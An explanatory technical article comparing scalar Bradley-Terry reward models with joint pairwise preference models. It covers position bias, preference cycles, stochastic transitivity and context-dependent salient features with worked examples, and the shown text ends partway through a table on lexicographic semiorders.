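# What joint pairwise preference models can represent that scalar reward models cannot

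## What do a scalar reward model and a joint pairwise model each compute?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. Developers use reward models to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns from these choices. The most common kind, the scalar reward model, reads one answer at a time and returns a single number. A joint pairwise model reads two answers to the same prompt in one input and returns the probability that a judge prefers the first. Both kinds can learn from the same data, but they differ in what they can express, how they fail and how much they cost to run.

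### Preference data and its uses

A record of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response a judge chose. The judge is usually a person and sometimes another language model. Some datasets contain many comparisons per prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes labelers who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Other datasets contain far fewer comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that a response is typically compared with just one other response, once. A single comparison is not enough to rate a response the way chess players are rated over hundreds of games, so the model has to predict the response's rating from its text.

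*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they let the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes many candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model has to rank responses that no human has compared.

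Judges disagree, so the quantity to predict is the preference probability P(i,j), the chance that a judge drawn from a stated population prefers response i to response j for a given prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) interprets it as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers i. The population matters because doctors and patients may well have different preference probabilities for the same two responses.

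It is often easier to work with the log-odds score, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, define as

s(i,j) = log [ P(i,j) / (1 − P(i,j)) ].

The score is zero when the judges split evenly, positive when most prefer i and negative when most prefer j. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.73, and a score of 2 to about 0.88.

### The scalar reward model

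A scalar reward model gives response i a reward r(i), without reference to any other response. To get from rewards to probabilities it needs a rule, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

s(i,j) = r(i) − r(j), or equivalently P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

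Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C rewards of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. A leads B by 1, so the model predicts that 73% of judges prefer A to B. B also leads C by 1, which gives 73%, and A leads C by 2, which gives 88%. Adding 100 to all three rewards would change none of these predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards.

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions about people that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, then picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a type of bell-shaped curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. So the model allows for disagreement, but only as variation around one shared scale of quality.

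Training chooses rewards that make the observed labels likely. For each record the loss is

−log P(chosen, rejected) = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ].

If the judge in the example chose A over B, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and the training step pushes the two rewards towards each other harder than it would have pushed them apart had the judge chosen A. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in detail, the network is a language model with an added linear layer that converts the internal state at the last token of the response into one number. During training the network processes the two responses separately, and their rewards are combined only in the loss, which subtracts one from the other.

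Sun and colleagues stress that a reward only has to put the responses in the right order to select the best one, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. Any increasing transformation of the true reward therefore picks the same winner.

### The joint pairwise model

A joint pairwise model processes both responses together before it scores either one. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced an early example called PairRanker. It joins the prompt and the two candidates into one sequence, with special markers between them, and feeds the sequence to a transformer. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compute its representation of each word partly from other words in the input. Its representation of a sentence in one response can therefore depend on the corresponding sentence in the other. PairRanker then computes a score for each candidate within that pair, and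 the difference between the two scores is its confidence that the first is better. The same candidate may get a different score in each pair.

Munos and colleagues prompt a language model with a text and two summaries, ask it to answer "1" or "2", and use supervised training to match its answers to human choices. The loss has the same form as before, except that the network outputs s(i,j) directly, so s(i,j) no longer has to equal r(i) − r(j). Developers can also skip this training and ask a capable language model which response is better, which is called pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the model grades a single response on its own.

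Feeding two responses into a model does not by itself make the model more expressive. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes a linear classifier trained on the difference between a language model's internal states for two responses. Because a weighted sum of a difference equals the difference of two weighted sums, this classifier is equivalent to scoring each response separately and subtracting one score from the other. A pairwise model is more expressive only if its computation does not split into a separate part for each response.

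### Order symmetry

If 73% of judges prefer A to B, then 27% prefer B to A, ignoring ties. A coherent model should therefore satisfy P(i,j) = 1 − P(j,i), or equivalently s(i,j) = −s(j,i). This requirement is called order symmetry. A scalar reward model always meets it, because swapping i and j changes the sign of r(i) − r(j). A joint model can violate it, so its order symmetry must come from training or from averaging over both orders.

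A pairwise model's verdict can depend heavily on the order of the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three small language models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the second verdict was not the reverse of the first. The rates were 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Some of these inconsistencies come from random variation between runs, so the rates overstate position bias. Models trained specifically to compare answers can have the same defect. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the accuracy of one pairwise reward model, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following test.

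The usual remedy is to shuffle the order of the two responses during training. This helps, but Zhang and colleagues describe the output of such models as still highly asymmetric. The remaining asymmetry can make test scores badly misleading. Kirin trained a small evaluator on a language model's internal states, shuffling the responses during training, but then tested it with the preferred response always first. It scored 94.9%. With the preferred response second, it scored 19.2%. In about three quarters of the pairs, it chose whichever response came first.

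The more dependable remedy is to run both orders and combine them:

s̄(i,j) = ½ [ s(i,j) − s(j,i) ].

Any constant bonus for appearing first cancels, and the result changes sign exactly when the responses swap. By this measure, Kirin's evaluator was right 64.7% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) applies both remedies to a joint judge. It trains on every pair in both orders and averages two runs, instead of using one, to get the final preference probability.

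### What each model is free to choose, and what it costs

Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, so a full description of the judges' preferences consists of six log-odds scores. A joint pairwise model with order symmetry can in principle set all six independently. A scalar reward model assigns four rewards, but only their differences matter, so it has three free numbers. Once s(A,B), s(B,C) and s(C,D) are fixed, the other three scores follow by addition. For example, s(A,C) must equal s(A,B) + s(B,C). For n responses, as Fang and colleagues note, the scalar model has n − 1 free numbers and the joint model has n(n−1)/2. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that rewards can reproduce a set of log-odds scores if and only if the scores sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that the rewards are then unique up to an added constant.

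When the true scores violate that condition, training still produces rewards, but they are a compromise among the pairs. Munos and colleagues show that this compromise depends on which responses the dataset contains, even with unlimited data. An ideal joint model doesn't depend on this, because it can match each pair without fitting another less accurately.

Restricting a model to scalar rewards also has a statistical benefit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) analyzes a toy case in which a scalar reward generates the preferences and judges label every pair of responses equally often. An unrestricted estimator uses only a pair's own labels to estimate its preference probability. With n responses, a reward estimator pools all n − 1 comparisons that involve a response, and the guaranteed bound on its worst error is smaller by a factor that grows like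 √n. For ten responses and 100 labels per pair, the bounds on the worst error in any probability are about 0.19 for the unrestricted estimator and 0.10 for the reward estimator, at 95% confidence. The gap should be smaller for real joint models, since a neural network shares its weights across all pairs. The reward estimator's advantage also depends on the scalar assumption being true. If it is false, more labels will not remove the error it causes.

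A scalar reward model needs one call per response, and comparing any two responses then only requires subtracting their scores. A joint pairwise model needs one call per pair, or two if it evaluates the pair in both orders.

| Responses to one prompt | Free numbers, scalar | Free numbers, joint | Calls, scalar | Calls, joint, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 10 | 55 | 11 | 110 |
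| 64 | 63 | 2,016 | 64 | 4,032 |

Each joint call also has a longer input, since it contains two responses. The counts in the table describe the standard designs, and other methods need fewer calls. Jiang and colleagues, who had eleven candidates per prompt, describe a knockout procedure that compares the current best candidate with each new one in turn and keeps the winner. It finds a top candidate in n − 1 comparisons, although the winner can depend on the starting order if the preferences form a cycle. Preference embedding models give each response a vector instead of a single number and need only n calls. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) scores all the candidates in a single call.

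### Three separate gains

A joint pairwise model could outperform a scalar one for three reasons, and higher accuracy does not show which one is responsible.

A scalar reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose most judges prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The model gives each response a single reward, and no three rewards can match all three preferences, so it must get at least one pair wrong. Munos and colleagues point out that a population can have cyclic preferences even when no individual's preferences are cyclic.

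Another is context dependence, where the weight that judges give to a feature changes with the competing response. Suppose judges prefer shorter answers only when both answers are correct. Their log-odds of preferring a short correct answer to a long correct one are 1, and their log-odds of preferring either of these to a wrong answer are 3. These preferences contain no cycle, so a scalar reward model can pick every winner. But it cannot match all the log-odds, because if the short answer's reward is 1 higher than the long answer's, its lead over the wrong answer must also be 1 larger.

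A joint model may be better at telling similar responses apart. Suppose two solutions to an algebra problem differ by a single minus sign. A scalar reward model scores each solution separately, and errors in the two scores can hide the small difference between them. A joint model can compare the texts directly at the line where they differ. Jiang and colleagues designed PairRanker for such cases, arguing that the outputs of good language models often differ only subtly and that even people find it hard to judge quality without a direct comparison.

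Cycles and context dependence concern what a model can represent. A scalar reward model compares responses by the difference of two numbers, which cannot express a cycle however big the network is or however many labels it is trained on. Discrimination is a matter of what a model can easily compute or learn, so it may matter even where the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true and a perfect set of rewards exists. In that case, a bigger network or more labels might close the gap between the two kinds of model.

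## Which patterns of preference can no scalar reward reproduce?

Which patterns a scalar reward cannot reproduce depends on how closely the rewards must match the preferences. The weakest requirement is that, of any two responses, the one most judges prefer gets the higher reward. A stricter requirement is that the size of the majority is also an increasing function of the gap between the two rewards. The strictest is that the rewards give the exact preference probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula. When preferences form a cycle, no scalar reward can meet any of these requirements. Other patterns rule out only the stricter ones, but they still matter because standard training is designed to meet the strictest.

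### Getting every majority right

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for finitely many responses without ties, scalar rewards can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

A scalar reward cannot reproduce a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction.

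For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. From any response, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. We can never return to an earlier response, because that would close a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, we must eventually reach one that nothing beats, and without ties this response beats all the others. We give it the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, so every response gets a lower reward than everything that beats it.

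The proof uses only the order of the rewards, not how the gap between them translates into a probability. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula therefore cannot make a scalar reward represent a cycle, as long as the option the majority prefers must have the higher reward.

Liu and colleagues also show that, when there are no ties, any cycle contains a cycle of three. If the shortest cycle had four or more members, A would beat B, B would beat the next response, and so on until Z beat A. Z could not also beat B, because dropping A would then leave a shorter cycle. So B would beat Z, and A, B and Z would form a cycle of three. A search for cycles therefore only has to check triples. When ties are allowed, checking triples can miss a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A ties with C and B ties with D, there is a cycle of four and none of three.

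In the standard example of a cycle among consistent judges, a third rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under certain assumptions about how judges' rankings vary, Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

### What training does with a cycle

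Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no rewards fit the preferences, training seeks the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. The expected training loss equals this average plus a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

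Suppose 90% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A, and the data compares each pair equally often. At the minimum of the loss, its slope is zero, which gives one condition for every response i:

Σⱼ P(i,j) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))), summing over the other responses j.

The left side is the response's total wins, the number of comparisons it should win if it meets every other response once. The right side is the total that the rewards predict. In this cycle every response has total wins of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and equal rewards predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Because the loss is convex, the only other solutions come from adding a constant to all the rewards, so the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair.

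The scalar model's average loss is log 2, or 0.693. A joint pairwise model could output 0.9 for each pair and reach 0.325, the loss that remains because the judges really do disagree. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in chess's Elo system, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three moves the same rating.

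Scalar rewards in the order A, B, C would pick winners better than the tie does, getting two of the three majorities right and agreeing with 63% of the individual labels. But any reward gaps that improve the predictions for A against B and B against C make the prediction for A against C worse, and these effects cancel when the rewards are nearly equal.

The avoidable loss from a cycle depends heavily on the cycle's strength. It falls from 0.368 when the majorities are 90% to 0.057 at 67% and 0.005 at 55%. So a scalar reward model can come very close to the best possible loss and still be unable to rank three responses correctly.

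A more detailed internal representation of the text doesn't remove this loss. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the avoidable loss into two parts, one from features too coarse to tell some responses apart and one from inconsistent comparisons among the responses the network can tell apart. They measure the inconsistency of a triple by adding the log-odds scores around the loop, s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A). The sum is zero for any scalar reward, 3 log 2 (about 2.08) for a cycle at two thirds, and about 6.59 for the cycle at 90%. For rewards whose predictions stay within certain limits, they prove a lower bound on the loss that grows with the square of this sum.

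Their example shows how coarse features can hide a cycle. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, the two responses get the same reward. Averaged together, they split the judges evenly against B, so the cycle is no longer visible. Finer features separate A from C, and the cycle reappears. Dong and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff, and in their experiments the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The tradeoff can't be a limit on the best unrestricted scalar reward, since a network can always ignore additional features, so it must come from how the reward is fitted or constrained.

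### Matching the size of the majority

Now suppose the rewards also have to account for how strongly judges prefer one response to another. Let

P(i,j) = F(r(i) − r(j)),

where F is any increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). Statisticians call F the link function. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, and the older Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal curve.

Every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If most judges prefer i to j and j to k, the reward gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, P(i,k) is at least as large as P(i,j) and P(j,k). For example, if 60% of judges prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then at least 80% must prefer A to C, whereas a majority would be enough to avoid a cycle.

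People sometimes violate this condition without producing a cycle. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose the largest 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67% against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two smaller rectangles. A scalar model can rank all three correctly, but if it gives the smaller two equal rewards, it must predict that the largest is chosen equally often against each.

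Studies differ on how often people violate strong stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review that found frequent violations, although weaker forms of transitivity usually held. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1997 study of economic choices in which the strong condition usually held but every specific link function failed. The choice of options may explain part of the difference. In the rectangle experiment, the violation arose because one pair was much easier to compare than another. Language model responses can vary in the same way, since two drafts that differ by one sentence are easier to compare than an essay and a poem.

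Using a rule other than subtraction doesn't avoid the condition. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, restates a theorem by Tversky and Russo about models that compute P(i,j) from the two rewards by any rule that makes the probability strictly rise with r(i) and strictly fall with r(j). Such a model exists exactly when the preferences satisfy a strict version of strong stochastic transitivity, in which majorities preferring A to B and B to C imply a larger majority than either preferring A to C. Ryan shows that the ordinary version corresponds to a slightly looser kind of model, where raising a reward may sometimes leave a probability unchanged. For example, if two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer A to C, the preferences satisfy the ordinary version but violate the strict one.

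If a higher reward didn't have to make a response more likely to be preferred, scalar rewards could reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences. Each response's reward could serve as a unique identifier, and the rule that converts two rewards into a preference probability could look up the right value for each pair.

### Why strong stochastic transitivity is not enough

Subtracting rewards imposes more than strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars, where the preference probabilities include

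P(1,2) = 6/8, P(3,4) = 5/8, P(1,3) = 7/8, P(2,4) = 1.

Since P(1,2) is larger than P(3,4), any increasing link requires r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4). Adding r(2) − r(3) to both sides gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4), so P(1,3) would have to be at least as large as P(2,4), but it is smaller.

Ordinary car buyers could produce these numbers. Suppose cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and car 1 is the most comfortable, followed by cars 2, 3 and 4. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise go by comfort, with some variation. Fuel economy therefore decides between cars 2 and 4, and comfort decides between cars 1 and 3. A scalar reward has to combine fuel economy and comfort into one scale.

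Shah and colleagues prove that such errors need not shrink as the number of items grows. For any set of four or more items, some preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but lie at least a fixed average distance from every model based on reward differences, so more data cannot eliminate the error.

They also find that dropping the link function increases estimation error surprisingly little. With one comparison for each pair of n items, the best possible worst-case squared error under strong stochastic transitivity shrinks roughly like 1/n, nearly as fast as under the Bradley-Terry model. Under moderate stochastic transitivity, where P(i,k) only has to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the worst-case error doesn't shrink as n grows. These results treat items as labels with no content. A neural network can use similarities between the response texts, so it may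 learn patterns that these estimators cannot.

### Matching the exact probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly only when log-odds scores add along a chain, so that s(A,C) = s(A,B) + s(B,C). This means the odds multiply. If 75% of judges prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so the odds of preferring A to C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. A figure of 85% would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but violate the Bradley-Terry model.

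When additivity holds, we can construct the rewards by choosing any response Z as a reference and setting r(i) = s(i,Z). Then s(i,j) = s(i,Z) + s(Z,j) = r(i) − r(j), as the model requires.

A scalar reward model trained on preferences that violate additivity can get the ranking wrong, even when a correct ranking exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows how with a family of three-player games. In one of them, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time, so there is no cycle and A is clearly first.

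The total wins are:

- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B: 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- C: 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce these totals. A higher reward raises a player's predicted result against every opponent, so the rewards rank the players in the same order as their total wins, and B gets a higher reward than A.

| Pair | True probability | Bradley-Terry fit |
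|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B beats C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The fit's average loss is 0.595, although 0.525 is achievable. Any rewards that don't place B above A give a loss of at least 0.606, so training reverses the top two players to lower the loss by 0.011.

Bertrand and colleagues map the failures numerically, but the condition is easy to derive. Let A beat both opponents with probability γ, and let B beat C with probability δ, both above one half. A's total wins are 2γ, and B's are (1 − γ) + δ. The fit wrongly puts B first when

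2γ < 1 − γ + δ, or equivalently 3γ < 1 + δ.

If B always beats C and a share γ of judges prefers A to each of them, B ranks above A whenever γ is below two thirds. A can therefore come second even when nearly two thirds of judges prefer it to each alternative.

### Total wins and the majority's choice

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows more generally that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that amounts to total pairwise wins. A population can therefore produce the same failure even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank colors in the order blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. A 60% majority prefers blue to each alternative, but red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward. The Bradley-Terry fit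 predicts that only 42% of people prefer blue to red.

Red is a defensible choice because it is everyone's first or second favorite, while two of the five people put blue last. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether blue or red should win. But a developer who wants the majority's choice will not get it from these rewards, and nothing in the loss function indicates that minimizing it favors red.

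Strong stochastic transitivity prevents this reversal when the data contains equally many comparisons of every pair. If most judges prefer i to j, then under this condition i does at least as well as j against every other response, so i also has more total wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that total wins then recover the true order in a broad class of models. Bertrand's game violates the condition, because A beats C only 55% of the time even though A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time.

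How often each pair is compared also affects the result. In Bertrand's game, suppose judges compare A with B k times as often as they compare either of the other pairs. The rewards of A and B are equal when k = (δ − γ)/(2γ − 1), which is 4 here, and A comes first when k is larger. Two teams could therefore sample the same judges honestly, but compare the pairs at different rates and train reward models that disagree about the best response.

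Lanctot and colleagues show a related effect with near-copies. In their example, agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, that estimate falls to about 63%, because the many close matches involving B outweigh the lopsided matches between A and C.

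The result about total wins assumes that the network can give each response any reward, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) states explicitly. With more limited reward functions, the Bradley-Terry fit can give a rejected response the higher reward even when every judge prefers the other response. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this can happen with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks.

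That failure comes from limited capacity, since an unrestricted scalar reward would respect unanimous preferences. If all the judges have consistent rankings and put A above B, then A has more total wins. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that, at least in an idealized setting, linear rewards respect unanimity when the set of comparisons is suitably balanced, though these rewards may still disagree with the majority.

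### What a different link function can repair

Some violations of additivity mean only that the logistic curve is the wrong link. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges exactly, but one label in ten is replaced by a coin flip. If 90% of judges prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. In the labels, these shares become 86%, 86% and 93.9%. Adding the observed log-odds would predict 97.4% for A over C, so the labels violate additivity. The original rewards still fit the labels perfectly if the link function levels off at 5% and 95%.

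With three responses and no ties, an increasing link can fit any preferences that satisfy the strict version of strong stochastic transitivity. With four or more, such a link may not exist, as the car example shows. No increasing link can fit Bertrand's game, even with three responses, and Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player a second number.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Can rewards rank them correctly? | Does some increasing link fit? | Does Bradley-Terry fit exactly? |
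|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No | No |

### Isolated pairs

All of these contradictions require several comparisons of responses to the same prompt. Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, and a scalar reward can fit any such dataset. For a prompt with responses i and j, setting r(j) = 0 and r(i) = s(i,j) makes the reward gap equal the log-odds score. Rewards depend on the prompt, so this choice doesn't constrain any other pair. If the judges are unanimous, the log-odds score is infinite, but a large enough reward gap brings the predicted preference as close to unanimity as desired.

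The formal condition in Pukdee and colleagues' paper likewise applies only to pairs compared in the data. A scalar reward can exactly fit the comparisons for any prompt where they form no closed loop. Even loops may be uninformative. The rankings of four to nine responses that OpenAI collected contain many loops, but a single labeler's ranking cannot contain a preference cycle.

The way developers build a dataset can also guarantee a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose they draw every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one, independently for each prompt. Let p₊(i) and p₋(i) be the chances that the strong and the weak model write response i. The odds that i rather than j is the preferred member of a pair are

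p₊(i) p₋(j) / [ p₊(j) p₋(i) ].

Pukdee and colleagues show that this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with r(i) = log [ p₊(i)/p₋(i) ]. A scalar reward will fit such a dataset perfectly whatever people actually prefer, because no person has compared the responses.

An exact fit to the observed pairs is weak evidence that a reward model predicts the other pairs accurately. Take four responses with the true order A, B, C, D, and suppose the data compares only A with C (60% prefer A), C with D (60% prefer C) and B with D (90% prefer B). These comparisons form a chain, so rewards can match all three. The predicted odds of preferring A to B are then 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%. The true probability could be 55% without violating strong stochastic transitivity.

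Even if each prompt in a dataset has only one pair, the data can reveal a cycle when the same pattern recurs across prompts. Suppose 90% of judges prefer brief answers to detailed ones, 90% prefer detailed answers to humorous ones, and 90% prefer humorous answers to brief ones, whatever the prompt. Each pair compares two styles picked at random. A scalar reward model could memorize the training data by giving humor a high reward on one prompt and a low reward on the next. But on a new prompt, it has to give a brief answer the same score whether the alternative is detailed or humorous. Its expected loss on new prompts is therefore at least 0.693, and it can match at most 63% of the labels on average. A joint pairwise model that has learned the pattern would have an expected loss of 0.325 and match 90% of the labels.

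## How can the verdict on one answer depend on the answer beside it?

A judge whose tastes never change can still produce preferences that no scalar reward fits, because different comparisons can draw the judge's attention to different qualities. For example, the judge may focus on accuracy when two answers disagree about a fact, but on style when they agree on the facts. This sometimes produces a preference cycle. In other cases the answers have a clear order, but the sizes of the majorities don't fit any single scale of quality.

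### Letting the pair select the features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn this idea into a formula. Each item i has known feature values U(i,1), U(i,2) and so on, and each feature k has a fixed weight w(k). For every pair, a selection function τ(i,j) returns the salient features, the ones that stand out in that comparison. The log-odds score is

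s(i,j) = Σ w(k) [ U(i,k) − U(j,k) ], summing only over the features k in τ(i,j).

If τ always returns every feature, the sum equals r(i) − r(j), where r(i) is the weighted total of item i's features, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. If τ varies, a feature can count in one comparison but not in another, so the score for i over k need not equal the score for i over j plus the score for j over k. Order symmetry still holds if τ returns the same features for both orders of a pair.

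Bower and Balzano use a rule that keeps the t features with the largest variance across the two items. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so these are the t features on which the items differ most.

Suppose three answers have the following scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness, each with a weight of 1: A = (2,1,0), B = (0,2,1) and C = (1,0,2). A judge who considers all three features gives every answer a total of 3 and is indifferent between them. A judge who considers only the largest difference compares A with B on accuracy, where A leads by 2, and prefers A with a probability of 88%. The same judge prefers B to C on clarity and C to A on completeness, each also with a probability of 88%. These preferences form a cycle, although the weights are the same throughout.

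This model is easy to train because Bower and Balzano fix the features and the selection rule in advance. Training only has to find the weights, by logistic regression on the feature differences with the unselected ones set to zero. The loss is convex even though the model can represent cycles. A joint pairwise model has no preset features or selection rule, so it has to learn from the texts which differences matter in which comparisons.

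### Three legislative districts

Bower and Balzano illustrate the model with American legislative districts. Many state constitutions require districts to be compact, usually without defining the word. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, showed people two districts at a time and asked which was more compact. For three of these districts, people judged A more compact than B 100% of the time, B more compact than C 67% of the time, and A more compact than C 70% of the time.

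These preferences contain no cycle, so a scalar reward can rank the districts in the order A, B, C. But if the win rate is an increasing function of the reward gap, A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, a condition of strong stochastic transitivity. No such function can therefore produce these percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 85% for A over B, 52% for B over C, and 85% for A over C.

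Bower and Balzano suggest that A stands out from B and C in how far its outline departs from a convex shape. B and C look alike in many respects, so people have to weigh all the features to choose between them. This explanation needs a further assumption to produce the actual numbers. If convexity alone decided both of A's comparisons, A's narrower win over C would mean that C is better than B on convexity, and other features would have to outweigh that advantage when people compare B with C. Alternatively, A's two comparisons could each involve another feature.

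The strength of the example depends on the number of judgments behind it. Bower and Balzano removed pairs with fewer than five judgments, which left 5,150 judgments on 94 pairs, an average of about 55 per pair. The least certain figure is the 67% for B over C. If most people actually find C more compact than B, the order becomes A, C, B, and the other two majorities fit it without any violation. If people were evenly divided, a majority of 67% or more in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time with 55 judgments, but 39% of the time with 12.

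The wider dataset gives some support. Bower and Balzano found 48 triples in which most people preferred i to j and j to k, and for which they also had judgments on i and k. Of these, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity, three violated the moderate version, and none formed a cycle. Some of the 17 are probably due to sampling error, which can easily reverse the order of two similar percentages.

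Bower and Balzano also tested whether a model trained on the pairs could predict how people rank whole sets of districts. They scored predictions by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best version of their model used only two of 27 features in each comparison. It scored higher than a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards on six of seven test sets, in one case by 0.48 to 0.20.

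Some of this advantage may come from the weakness of linear rewards. RankNet, a small neural network that gives each district a scalar reward, outperformed the linear model on all seven sets, but the salient-feature model outperformed RankNet on six. Five of the seven sets came from the same four undergraduates. In a second experiment, people judged which of two shoes looked more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable, and the salient-feature and linear models were within two percentage points of each other. People had not compared any three shoes in all three pairings, so the data could not show a violation of transitivity.

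### How a threshold creates a cycle

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) shows that a threshold rule like the one the car buyers used can produce cycles. Under such a rule, an employer who knows test scores are unreliable might choose the candidate with the higher IQ only if the gap exceeds 3 points, and otherwise choose the more experienced one. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

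The same rule can apply to answers. Suppose three answers have (accuracy, clarity) scores of A = (9,1), B = (8,2) and C = (7,3), and accuracy decides between two answers only when their accuracy scores differ by at least 2.

| Pair | Accuracy gap | Deciding feature | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Clarity, 1 against 2 | B |
| B and C | 1 | Clarity, 2 against 3 | C |
| A and C | 2 | Accuracy, 9 against 7 | A |

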